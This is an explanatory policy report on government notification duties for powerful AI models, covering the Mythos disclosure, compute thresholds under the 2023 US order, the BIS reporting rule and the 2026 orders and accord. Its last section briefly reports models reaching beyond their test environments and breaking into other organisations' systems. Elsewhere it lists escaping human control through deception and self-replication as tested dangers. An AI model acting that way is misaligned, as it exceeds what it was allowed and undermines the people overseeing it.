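# Pre-deployment notification duties for privately built powerful AI

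## What a notification duty is and why governments want one

An AI notification duty requires a developer to tell a public authority about a powerful AI system before or soon after training, using or releasing it. The developer does not have to wait for permission. The United States imposed such a duty in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on returning to office. The European Union, China and several US states have their own versions.

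These rules differ considerably in what they require and when, but governments want them for much the same reason. Private companies build the most capable models and hold the test results, so officials may not know that a dangerous model exists until its maker announces it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the worst case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model that no official has heard of. A milder case arose in April 2026.

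### The Mythos disclosure

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, announced that it had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. According to the announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had already found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic did not make the model generally available, but gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software.

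No federal rule required Anthropic to tell the US government about its Mythos model before announcing it, but it did. The announcement mentions "ongoing discussions" with US officials about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, and Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that co-founder Jack Clark later confirmed the briefing. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing a CNBC report, said that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent had questioned the heads of Anthropic and other technology companies about the security of AI models a week before the announcement, so the top of the administration knew about Mythos before the public did.

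Others had less warning. On the day of the announcement, Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting at short notice, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). More than a week later, federal agencies were still asking the White House budget office whether they could use the model, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the cybersecurity agency ENISA, which was due to be the first EU body with access, was still waiting for it at the start of June.

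Bailey (2026), in *A New AI Model Just Changed the Cybersecurity Game. Washington Wasn’t Ready*, describes an administration "caught flat-footed" and partly blames the administration itself. In March the Defense Secretary had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and a company with that label is badly placed to brief the government candidly. The earlier briefings suggest that "flat-footed" is a little strong, but they took place because Anthropic chose to hold them and decided what to say and when, and another company might not hold any. Clark himself said that Mythos was no "special model" (Fortune, 2026), and within a month OpenAI had a limited preview of a model with similar skills.

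### The life of a model

How early a government can learn about a model depends on how companies develop models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the process into design, training, enhancement and deployment. For notification, it helps to divide it into smaller stages.

The developer first plans the model by choosing its structure, data and amount of computing power, and reserves the chips. During pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. This stage has traditionally used most of the computing power. Later training turns the model into a usable product through worked examples, human ratings of its answers and practice on tasks. Meanwhile, the developer tests successive snapshots of the model and may bring in outsiders. Anthropic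 writes in the system card for Mythos, the technical document that accompanied the announcement, that government organisations were among its outside testers.

Next comes internal deployment, when the company's own staff use the model. Anthropic held a 24-hour review of Mythos before this step because it feared the model might damage the company's systems. It then opened an early version to staff on 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. A gap of weeks is normal, according to *Scaling Securely*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies increasingly use internally deployed models to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. After internal deployment, a developer may give limited access to chosen customers, as Anthropic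 did. Finally, it may release the model, either as a service or by publishing its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Frontier AI Regulation* that development and deployment are hard to tell apart, because developers often use a model internally and try it out on paid testers well before wide deployment. Development can also continue after release, since anyone who has the weights can train the model further without having planned or pre-trained it. In March 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting Meta's LLaMA in an attempt to imitate ChatGPT. A duty that applies only to pre-training does not cover people who start from an existing model.

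Many rules nonetheless attach to the scale of training, and measure it by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of tokens processed),

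where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model with 500 billion parameters that processes 35 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3.5 × 10¹³), or roughly 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second would need some 3,000 years for this, and ten thousand such chips about four months. (FLOP counts operations. The similar-looking FLOP/s measures speed.)

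Regulators like to use compute because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Sastry and colleagues add that compute is easy to measure and verify, and that large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in one place, which are hard to hide. But compute is only a proxy for danger. They also warn that narrow models trained with little compute can have dangerous abilities, and Anderljung and colleagues note that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model without a record amount of compute.

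### Five instruments

A government that wants to hear about AI development has several legal instruments available, and many laws mix them.

Registration puts a person or an activity on an official list. In the United States, for instance, most people who possess certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register with the federal government, which keeps a database of who works with them. The programme also includes security checks and inspections, but registration alone would need neither.

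Advance notice concerns a single event. For example, a company tells an agency in May that it will begin a large training run in June. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes such a duty as the first step in regulating frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

A notice with a review window gives officials time to examine the model before the developer may proceed. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day review window for models with strong hacking abilities, but gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

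Under a notification duty with a review window, a developer may go ahead if the authority does not respond in time, whereas a developer that needs a licence must wait for approval. For example, a manufacturer may not sell a new drug until it has passed the required tests and the regulator has approved it.

California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. An incident report comes too late to prevent the incident it covers, though it may give warning of the next one.

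### The parts of a duty

Any notification duty has seven parts, whatever its subject. The right-hand column below fills them in for an invented rule on large training runs.

| Part | What it settles | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The people or organisations that owe the notice | Any company training a model in the country |
| Trigger | The fact that brings the duty into force | A planned training run above 10²⁶ FLOP |
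| Contents | What the notice must include | Start date, expected compute, security of the weights, planned tests |
| Timing | When the notice is due | 30 days before the run begins |
| Recipient | The authority that gets it | A national testing institute |
| Consequence | What the authority may do next | Ask questions and request tests, but not stop the run |
| Penalty | The price of filing late, falsely or not at all | A fine |

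Small changes in one part of a notification duty can make the other parts ineffective. In the case of Mythos, the choice of trigger would have determined whether and when a notice was due. If the run was large enough, a trigger based on planned compute would have produced a notice before pre-training began, and so before Anthropic could have known how good the model would be at breaking into software. A trigger at internal deployment would have produced one by 24 February. A trigger based on measured hacking ability would have depended on when the company ran its tests and how it read them. A trigger at general release would have produced no notice in April, because there was no general release. The Center for European Policy Analysis reads the EU's AI Act as having much the same problem as this last trigger, since in its account the Act's obligations for models begin when a company places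 a model on the European market.

Coverage and trigger also interact. The invented rule applies only to companies, so it leaves out individuals. Rewriting it to cover "any person" would change little, because very few individuals could pay for 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold would cover more individuals, but also many university groups and start-ups whose models pose no comparable risk.

### The case for notice, and the doubts

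*Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, made an early and influential case for giving governments this kind of visibility. Its 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The paper starts from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear in a model without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly through publication, imitation or theft. If this is right, a regulator who waits for harm in a particular industry will act too late, and has to examine models while companies are still developing them. That requires information only the developers have, which the paper suggests obtaining through voluntary disclosure, compulsory reporting, audits and protection for whistleblowers.

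The most practical benefit of notification is time to prepare. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) warns that threats from new AI abilities may otherwise arrive before defenders have countermeasures ready. When Anthropic announced Mythos, 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, according to Cyber Daily. Bailey reports that the Firefox browser team, using Mythos, fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months together, which suggests how much defenders can do in a few weeks. But the team made that gain because it had the model. Being told that the model existed would not have fixed any bugs, and early notice helps only those who can act on it.

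Notice also gives governments information they can use to write later rules. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, cite the early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address general-purpose models, as an example of legislators caught off guard. *The Closing Window* says that governments need to recognise when restraint becomes necessary, and should do so before AI systems can automate AI research.

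A notification duty is also less burdensome than a licence. The developer keeps its own timetable, and the authority does not need to be able to judge every model before anyone can use it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* argues that a company planning an expensive training run already assesses the risks, so sharing the assessment with a government adds little work. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the most dangerous activities, and thought in 2023 that requiring them for the models of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

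The claim about cost is plausible for a company with a compliance department but less so for a small laboratory. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warn that regulation can strengthen established firms, and say it should burden developers with fewer resources as little as possible.

Notification also creates a risk of leaks. Rival companies and foreign intelligence services would both have reason to steal a file describing the most capable unreleased models, their weaknesses and the security around them. Anderljung and colleagues recommend that governments collect only what they clearly need, delete it on a schedule and show it to few people. But an agency that holds less information and lets fewer of its staff see it will also notice less.

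Some critics fear that notification duties will turn into licensing, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes such a path, from notice through compulsory risk assessment to prior approval. This could happen without legislation. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos, though Anthropic described its talks with officials as collaborative.

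Governments may still be unable to act on the notifications they receive. Kolt and colleagues want the recipient to have secure systems, technical competence, the legal authority and resources to respond, and enough independence to be impartial, a combination they call a new "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. FAS found that no part of the US government was clearly responsible for responding to particular AI threats. The reaction to Mythos partly supports these concerns. One administration official told Axios that the government had a responsibility to evaluate every model, and also accused Anthropic of "fear tactics". An agency that cannot run its own tests would struggle to tell whether a developer's warning is accurate or a sales pitch.

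## Reports triggered by training compute: the US order of 2023

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Most of the order gave tasks to federal agencies, but section 4.2 also affected private developers. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies building very large models and from anyone who owned the machines to train them. Because the main trigger was training compute, a company could have to report before its model existed.

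### What section 4.2 required

The model reports covered what the order calls dual-use foundation models. Such a model is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and is useful in many settings. It also performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards against such uses.

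The duty to report on models applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" them, according to the text in the Federal Register (2023). A company had to describe its current and planned training, including the physical and digital security protecting it. It had to state who owned the weights, who held them, and how it protected them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities, and explain how it had responded.

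The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects: making biological weapons easier to obtain, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The clause did not require companies to run tests, so a company that had not tested its model for hacking ability had nothing to report on that subject.

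The duty to report on computing clusters was simpler and covered more people. It applied to "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities" that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster, whereas the clause on models mentioned only companies. They had to report the cluster's existence, location and total computing power. Another part of section 4.2 dealt with foreign customers of US cloud providers. Section 4.2 gave the government no review window and no power to stop a training run.

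### The thresholds in numbers

The definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the model can do, so the order added numerical thresholds that a company could check before training. These thresholds would apply until the Secretary of Commerce set others.

| Subject of the report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
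| A computing cluster | Peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, in one data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits a second |

The rule of thumb that training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens shows how large a 10²⁶ model is. For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Some models use only part of their parameters for any one token, and for those models only the active parameters count. A model with 10¹² (one trillion) active parameters reaches the threshold when

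6 × 10¹² × tokens = 10²⁶, so tokens ≈ 1.7 × 10¹³,

or about 17 trillion tokens.

The cluster threshold fits this figure. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so suppose that a cluster at the threshold runs at 40 per cent of its peak speed. It then performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. The owner of a cluster a quarter of the size would not have to report it, but a company could still train a reportable model on it in about four months.

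*The AI Executive Order*, an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the top speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of the time, as 1,979 trillion operations a second. At that speed, a cluster of about 50,000 chips would reach the threshold. But Nvidia's figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero. Without it, the speed halves and the cluster would need about 100,000 chips. The order did not specify which figure to use.

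Few if any models in 2023 had used enough training compute to require a report. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, about 1/318 of the order's general threshold of 10²⁶. Morrison Foerster cites a report in Time that officials chose a threshold just above existing models, which the next generation would probably pass. The European Union set its own threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

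The biological threshold, 10²³ operations, was far stricter than the general threshold of 10²⁶. It was about a third of GPT-3's training compute, and a computing cluster just large enough to be reportable could pass it in 42 minutes. It also fitted badly with the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Morrison Foerster suggest that any model above either threshold would necessarily meet that definition, which is plausible at 10²⁶ but not at 10²³. A model with seven billion parameters reaches 10²³ after training on 2.4 trillion tokens. The definition requires "tens of billions" of parameters and training on "broad data", and DNA sequences are hardly broad. The order left it unclear whether the developer of such a model had to report.

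### The rule that BIS proposed

The Commerce Department gave the work to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and surveys the industries that supply the military. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have turned the order into a regular filing duty (Federal Register, 2024).

Anyone covered would have had to email BIS each quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, about any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any large cluster planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the filer would have had 30 days to answer. BIS could have returned an incomplete answer for correction within 14 days and asked follow-up questions due in seven days. After its last reportable activity, a filer would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

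The first email could be short, because companies would have given the substance in their answers to BIS's questions. BIS had to ask about the order's three subjects, but the rule stated that its questions "may not be limited to" them. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) points out that this gave BIS very broad power to gather information, backed by possible civil and criminal penalties. A company could tell in advance whether it had to file, but could not predict everything BIS might ask.

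The rule applied to any "covered U.S. person", which meant any US citizen or permanent resident, any organisation formed under US law, and any individual located in the United States. The order's clause on models named only companies, so the rule went further by including individuals. The rule also defined "company" broadly, in a way that could include universities and research centres.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all "well-resourced technology companies". It put their combined work at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time. This resolves much of the concern about small firms, but only because the thresholds excluded them.

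The rule also raised the minimum network speed for a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, excluded sparsity from the calculation, and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. It left biological models to a separate survey.

The quarterly reporting schedule was a weak point. Suppose a company filed on 15 April, decided on 20 April to train a large model, and started on 1 May with a cluster at the threshold. It would finish the run around the end of May, but its next notice would not be due until 15 July, and BIS might not have detailed answers until mid-August. The rule would not have stopped the company from releasing the model in the meantime. Pistillo and Stix (2024) observed in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* that the United States had still not settled how much of the reporting had to happen before deployment.

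The same gap could have affected Anthropic's Mythos model if the rule had been in force and the training run had exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic's staff began using the model between the filing dates of 15 January and 15 April. Unless BIS was already asking questions, it might have received test results from those weeks only after the public announcement.

The companies most affected wanted changes but did not oppose the duty itself. According to Bullock, Anthropic asked to file twice a year, to have more time to answer, and for the data to be handled securely. OpenAI wanted standard questions, limited to national security. Filing twice a year would have cut the paperwork but lengthened the time between notices, unless BIS had also required a prompt report whenever plans changed.

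### Can a developer know its compute in advance?

A developer can estimate its compute in two ways before training. It can multiply the planned parameters and tokens, as above. Or it can multiply the number of chips it has booked by their peak speed, the share of that speed it expects to achieve and the length of the booking. The two results should roughly agree, and a large difference would be a reason to check the plan.

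The order's cluster reports would have helped BIS make the second estimate itself. A cluster with a peak speed of 10²⁰ operations a second can perform at most about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day. If its owner reported the cluster but no large training run, BIS could have asked the owner what the machines were doing. They might have been serving customers or training several smaller models.

However, an estimate reflects the developer's plan, which can change during training. Training a model with 10¹² active parameters on 16 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold. If early results are good and the developer adds another trillion tokens, the total rises to 1.02 × 10²⁶, and the developer must then notify the government of a run that is already under way.

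The amount of later training is harder to predict because developers may continue it for as long as the model improves. BIS counted any process by which a model learns from data, including training on human ratings. When a model practises tasks, it generates many attempts before it learns from them, and the rule did not specify whether the computing behind those attempts counted.

It also did not explain how to add up separate runs. The order referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, which could be read to include a modified copy of a very large model, since the original training went into the copy too. The BIS rule referred to a training run of that size, so a person who downloaded such a model and modified it with a small amount of further training would not have had to file. A developer who trained one model in several stages, each below the threshold, might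 have argued that they did not have to file either.

A company can calculate in advance whether it will cross a compute threshold, so it can plan to stay below it. Morrison Foerster expected some developers to build models and clusters just under the limits, as Nvidia had designed chips just under the limits in US export controls. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the use of computing thresholds. The objection grows stronger as training gets cheaper, although the order required the Secretary to keep the thresholds up to date.

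These difficulties matter most close to the threshold. A company planning a run of 10²⁷ operations knows that it will pass 10²⁶, even if its estimate is off by half. For runs near the threshold, BIS could have required a notice at, say, half that amount, counted all of a model's training together, and asked for an update as soon as a plan changed.

### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

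An executive order can bind private companies only if the Constitution or an act of Congress gives the President that power. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 Korean War law that lets the President direct industry for national defence. Section 705 lets him demand information and reports from "any person" as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. He can also demand information to study whether US industry can support national defence. The Act defines national defence broadly, including homeland security, energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure.

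BIS already used section 705 to survey industries, but Mondaq's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future With Quarterly Reports* explains that under BIS's existing regulations, nobody had to report until BIS sent out a survey. Bullock adds that these surveys were usually done once and led to a long written assessment. BIS carried out one on artificial intelligence in 1994. The 2024 rule would have required reports every quarter, with no end date.

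Critics argued that the Act did not authorize the order's requirements. Neil Chilson, a policy analyst, told a House hearing in March 2024 that the President had no authority to impose the order's obligations on private companies (The Washington Times, 2024). He thought the order would let the government monitor a whole industry for risks unrelated to production.

Mehra (2025) argues in *Executive Orders on AI* that the President may collect information only to administer the Act, which exists to ensure that the country has the goods its defence needs. Past presidents mostly used it to address shortages of tangible goods, such as ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI was not in short supply, and Mehra thinks the reports were better suited to preparing future regulation. She adds that courts might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges hesitate to find that Congress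 has delegated decisions of great economic or political importance unless it clearly said so.

Bullock had reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. He found nothing in the Act that limits surveys to a single occasion, and noted that presidents of both parties had used the Act for purposes far from arms production, such as supplying natural gas to California during the 2000–2001 energy crisis. BIS also tried to show a direct link to defence. It explained in its proposal that manufacturers were already building AI into military equipment, so the government needed to know which models were available, whether they were reliable and secure, and what an enemy could do with them.

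Section 4.2 refers to national defence and critical infrastructure, and its reporting requirements cover biological weapons and software attacks. Mehra's argument that the order pursued aims unrelated to defence therefore does not fit this section. The passages she quotes, about fraud, bias and the labelling of AI-generated content, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and policy (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, 2023). Her argument about production is stronger, because a permanent file of safety tests is quite different from a survey of what factories can make.

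Mehra also accepts that a president could probably require AI companies to disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. The two sides therefore disagree more about how close the link to defence must be than about whether the Act can ever support AI reports. No court settled the matter before the order was revoked. Bullock thought only a company subject to the rule could realistically sue, and none of the leading developers seemed interested.

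Biden's use of the Defense Production Act mattered again in February 2026, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the same Act to make Anthropic supply its models on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this an enormous escalation, because Biden had used only the Act's information-gathering powers, whereas Hegseth was probably threatening to use its powers to compel companies to supply the government. But he also thinks Biden's order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all.

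### One survey before the revocation

On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use foundation models. Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* confirms that major AI developers and computing providers answered. BIS's announcement of the proposed rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called this a "pilot survey".

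The proposal does not name the companies or describe their answers. Section 705 forbids publishing such material unless the President decides that keeping it secret would harm national defence. This protects trade secrets and security details, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the government learned anything useful.

The survey could not reveal developers that officials did not already know about, because BIS had to identify a company before it could send the questions. Under the proposed rule, a company that passed the threshold would have had to notify BIS without being asked.

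That rule never took effect, so no company ever owed a quarterly notice. The public comment period ended on 11 October 2024, and BIS had not issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the revocation among his "initial rescissions".

An executive order let the government question developers within three months, without waiting for Congress, but it lasted less than 15 months because it depended on one president's policy. A final rule would have been harder to remove, since an agency must normally propose a repeal and take public comments before it withdraws a regulation. BIS took more than ten months to publish its proposal, and because of that delay an election could still end the duty. Bullock would have preferred Congress to pass a law that explicitly authorised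 the reports.

The revocation did not change section 705, so a later president could order another survey. But most of the Defense Production Act's powers are temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave their expiry date as 30 September 2026 and described a bill that would extend them for five years. A stopgap funding bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) would move the date to 11 December 2026. The stopgap law signed in September runs out on the same day, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

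## Early government access before release: the US orders and accord of 2026

The Trump administration had revoked Biden's order, but after Anthropic announced Mythos, it started looking for another way to see models early. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by early May 2026 the White House was at most weeks from an agreement with the leading developers, which were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

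On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, less than two weeks after shelving a draft. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework indefinitely. The order offers developers a way to show officials a model before other outsiders get it. It does not require them to tell the government anything, and a company that chooses not to take part faces no penalty under the order.

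### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with developers. It gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to create a test for AI models and a framework for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and the Department of Homeland Security share the work. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects military networks, and Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian federal networks. A model that crosses the threshold becomes a "covered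 frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting several officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA.

Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The government must protect the model against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, organisations that get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

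The order counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, which normally comes before the public release, and sets no interval between the two. News reports, including WIRED's, often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release.

Biden's order used training compute as its main trigger, whereas this one uses a measured capability. A model trained with little compute could qualify, as could a modified copy of someone else's model. But a developer can calculate a model's training compute in advance, and it cannot do the same for the model's score on a classified test. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company without government contacts may not know that its model is near the threshold. The government can test an open-weight model once the weights are public, but it needs the developer's help to test an unreleased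 one.

The test also covers only cyber capabilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although Biden's order covered both dangers.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models, so it gives officials no power to stop a developer from publishing its weights.

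The order does more than Biden's to help the government use what it learns. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with industry that would find and confirm software flaws and coordinate patches. It also directed CISA to help agencies and small operators, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

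### Ninety, thirty or fourteen days

The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days of access, which the signed order reduced to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. BGR found only one other notable change to the section, which added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the three departments must consult.

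Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos on 7 April 2026. Under a full 30-day notice period, government access would have begun on 8 March, twelve days after Anthropic's own staff started using the model. Under a 14-day period it would have begun on 24 March, and under a 90-day period on 7 January, almost seven weeks before Anthropic considered the model safe enough for its own staff. Officials would probably have received an unfinished version, and tests of an early version can miss abilities that later training brings out.

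Ninety days is also a long time commercially, since OpenAI followed Mythos with a similar model within a month. Thirty days might be only a small burden on a developer, because officials could run their tests during internal deployment. But the order sets only a maximum, so a developer that gave the government two days would still be within the framework as the order describes it.

### The separate agreements with CAISI

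The Commerce Department had arranged its own early access before Trump signed the order. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that in early May the department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024 with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute.

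The agreements do not depend on the NSA's threshold, which did not yet exist when the companies signed, so CAISI can examine a model that the NSA would not designate. They also give the government a standing relationship with each developer, which helps them arrange secure access and agree on tests before a new model arrives. When testing happens before release, the government gets advance notice of the model. But the agreements cover only the companies that sign them, and no federal law penalises a company that declines.

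The June order left CAISI's role uncertain. It assigned the benchmark to the NSA and its partners and required only that Commerce be consulted through NIST, CAISI's parent body. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described a fight inside the White House over who should review models and how much the public should see. Officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order.

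CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November its staff were also reporting informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which raised concerns about its independence. A developer that gives a testing body early access has reason to care who else sees the results. The public also has less reason to trust a favourable result if political staff oversee the testers and nobody publishes the reports.

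### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

The government influenced a major release before the framework existed. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6, having already shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities. At the officials' request, the company first released a limited preview to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. This account comes from the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

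GPT-5.6 is the clearest known case of advance notice in 2026. OpenAI told the government about the model before launch, officials responded, and the company changed its plans. No formal penalty applied, but two weeks earlier the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market, so OpenAI knew officials had other ways to stop a release.

Executive Order 14409 provides for government access before trusted partners receive a model, but officials asked OpenAI to pause between its release to partners and its release to everyone else. The order sets no limit on a pause at that stage.

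### A framework that outsiders could not read

On 3 August an official confirmed that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. The White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, White House staff reviewed it with industry, and three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that the administration did not plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the companies at the review included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. On 10 September CBS News reported that the framework was still not public.

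There is a reasonable case for keeping the test itself secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services would also learn from a published test which abilities worry US officials most.

That argument does not justify keeping the procedure secret, because publishing an address for enquiries, a timetable and the rules for choosing partners would not help anyone cheat on a hacking test. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the government would not reveal which companies the framework covers, how it evaluates their models, who the trusted partners are or even which companies it invited.

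The secrecy matters most to developers outside the group. Smaller laboratories objected to it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, and critics warned that the government might be quietly deciding who gets a head start. A bank or software company with early access to a strong hacking model can fix its flaws before its competitors know about theirs. A small firm willing to have its model tested may also not know whom to ask, so the government could lose voluntary notice from the developers it knows least about.

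Secrecy also makes the scheme hard to judge. Outsiders cannot tell whether a newly released model went through a review, how long the review lasted or what the reviewers found unless a company or an official discloses this.

### The accord of 29 September

Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments, in some cases breaking into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later White House statements list under SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

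*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control in the two-page text. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. It should have an internal team that checks whether this monitoring works, and an outside auditor who checks it independently. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they find.

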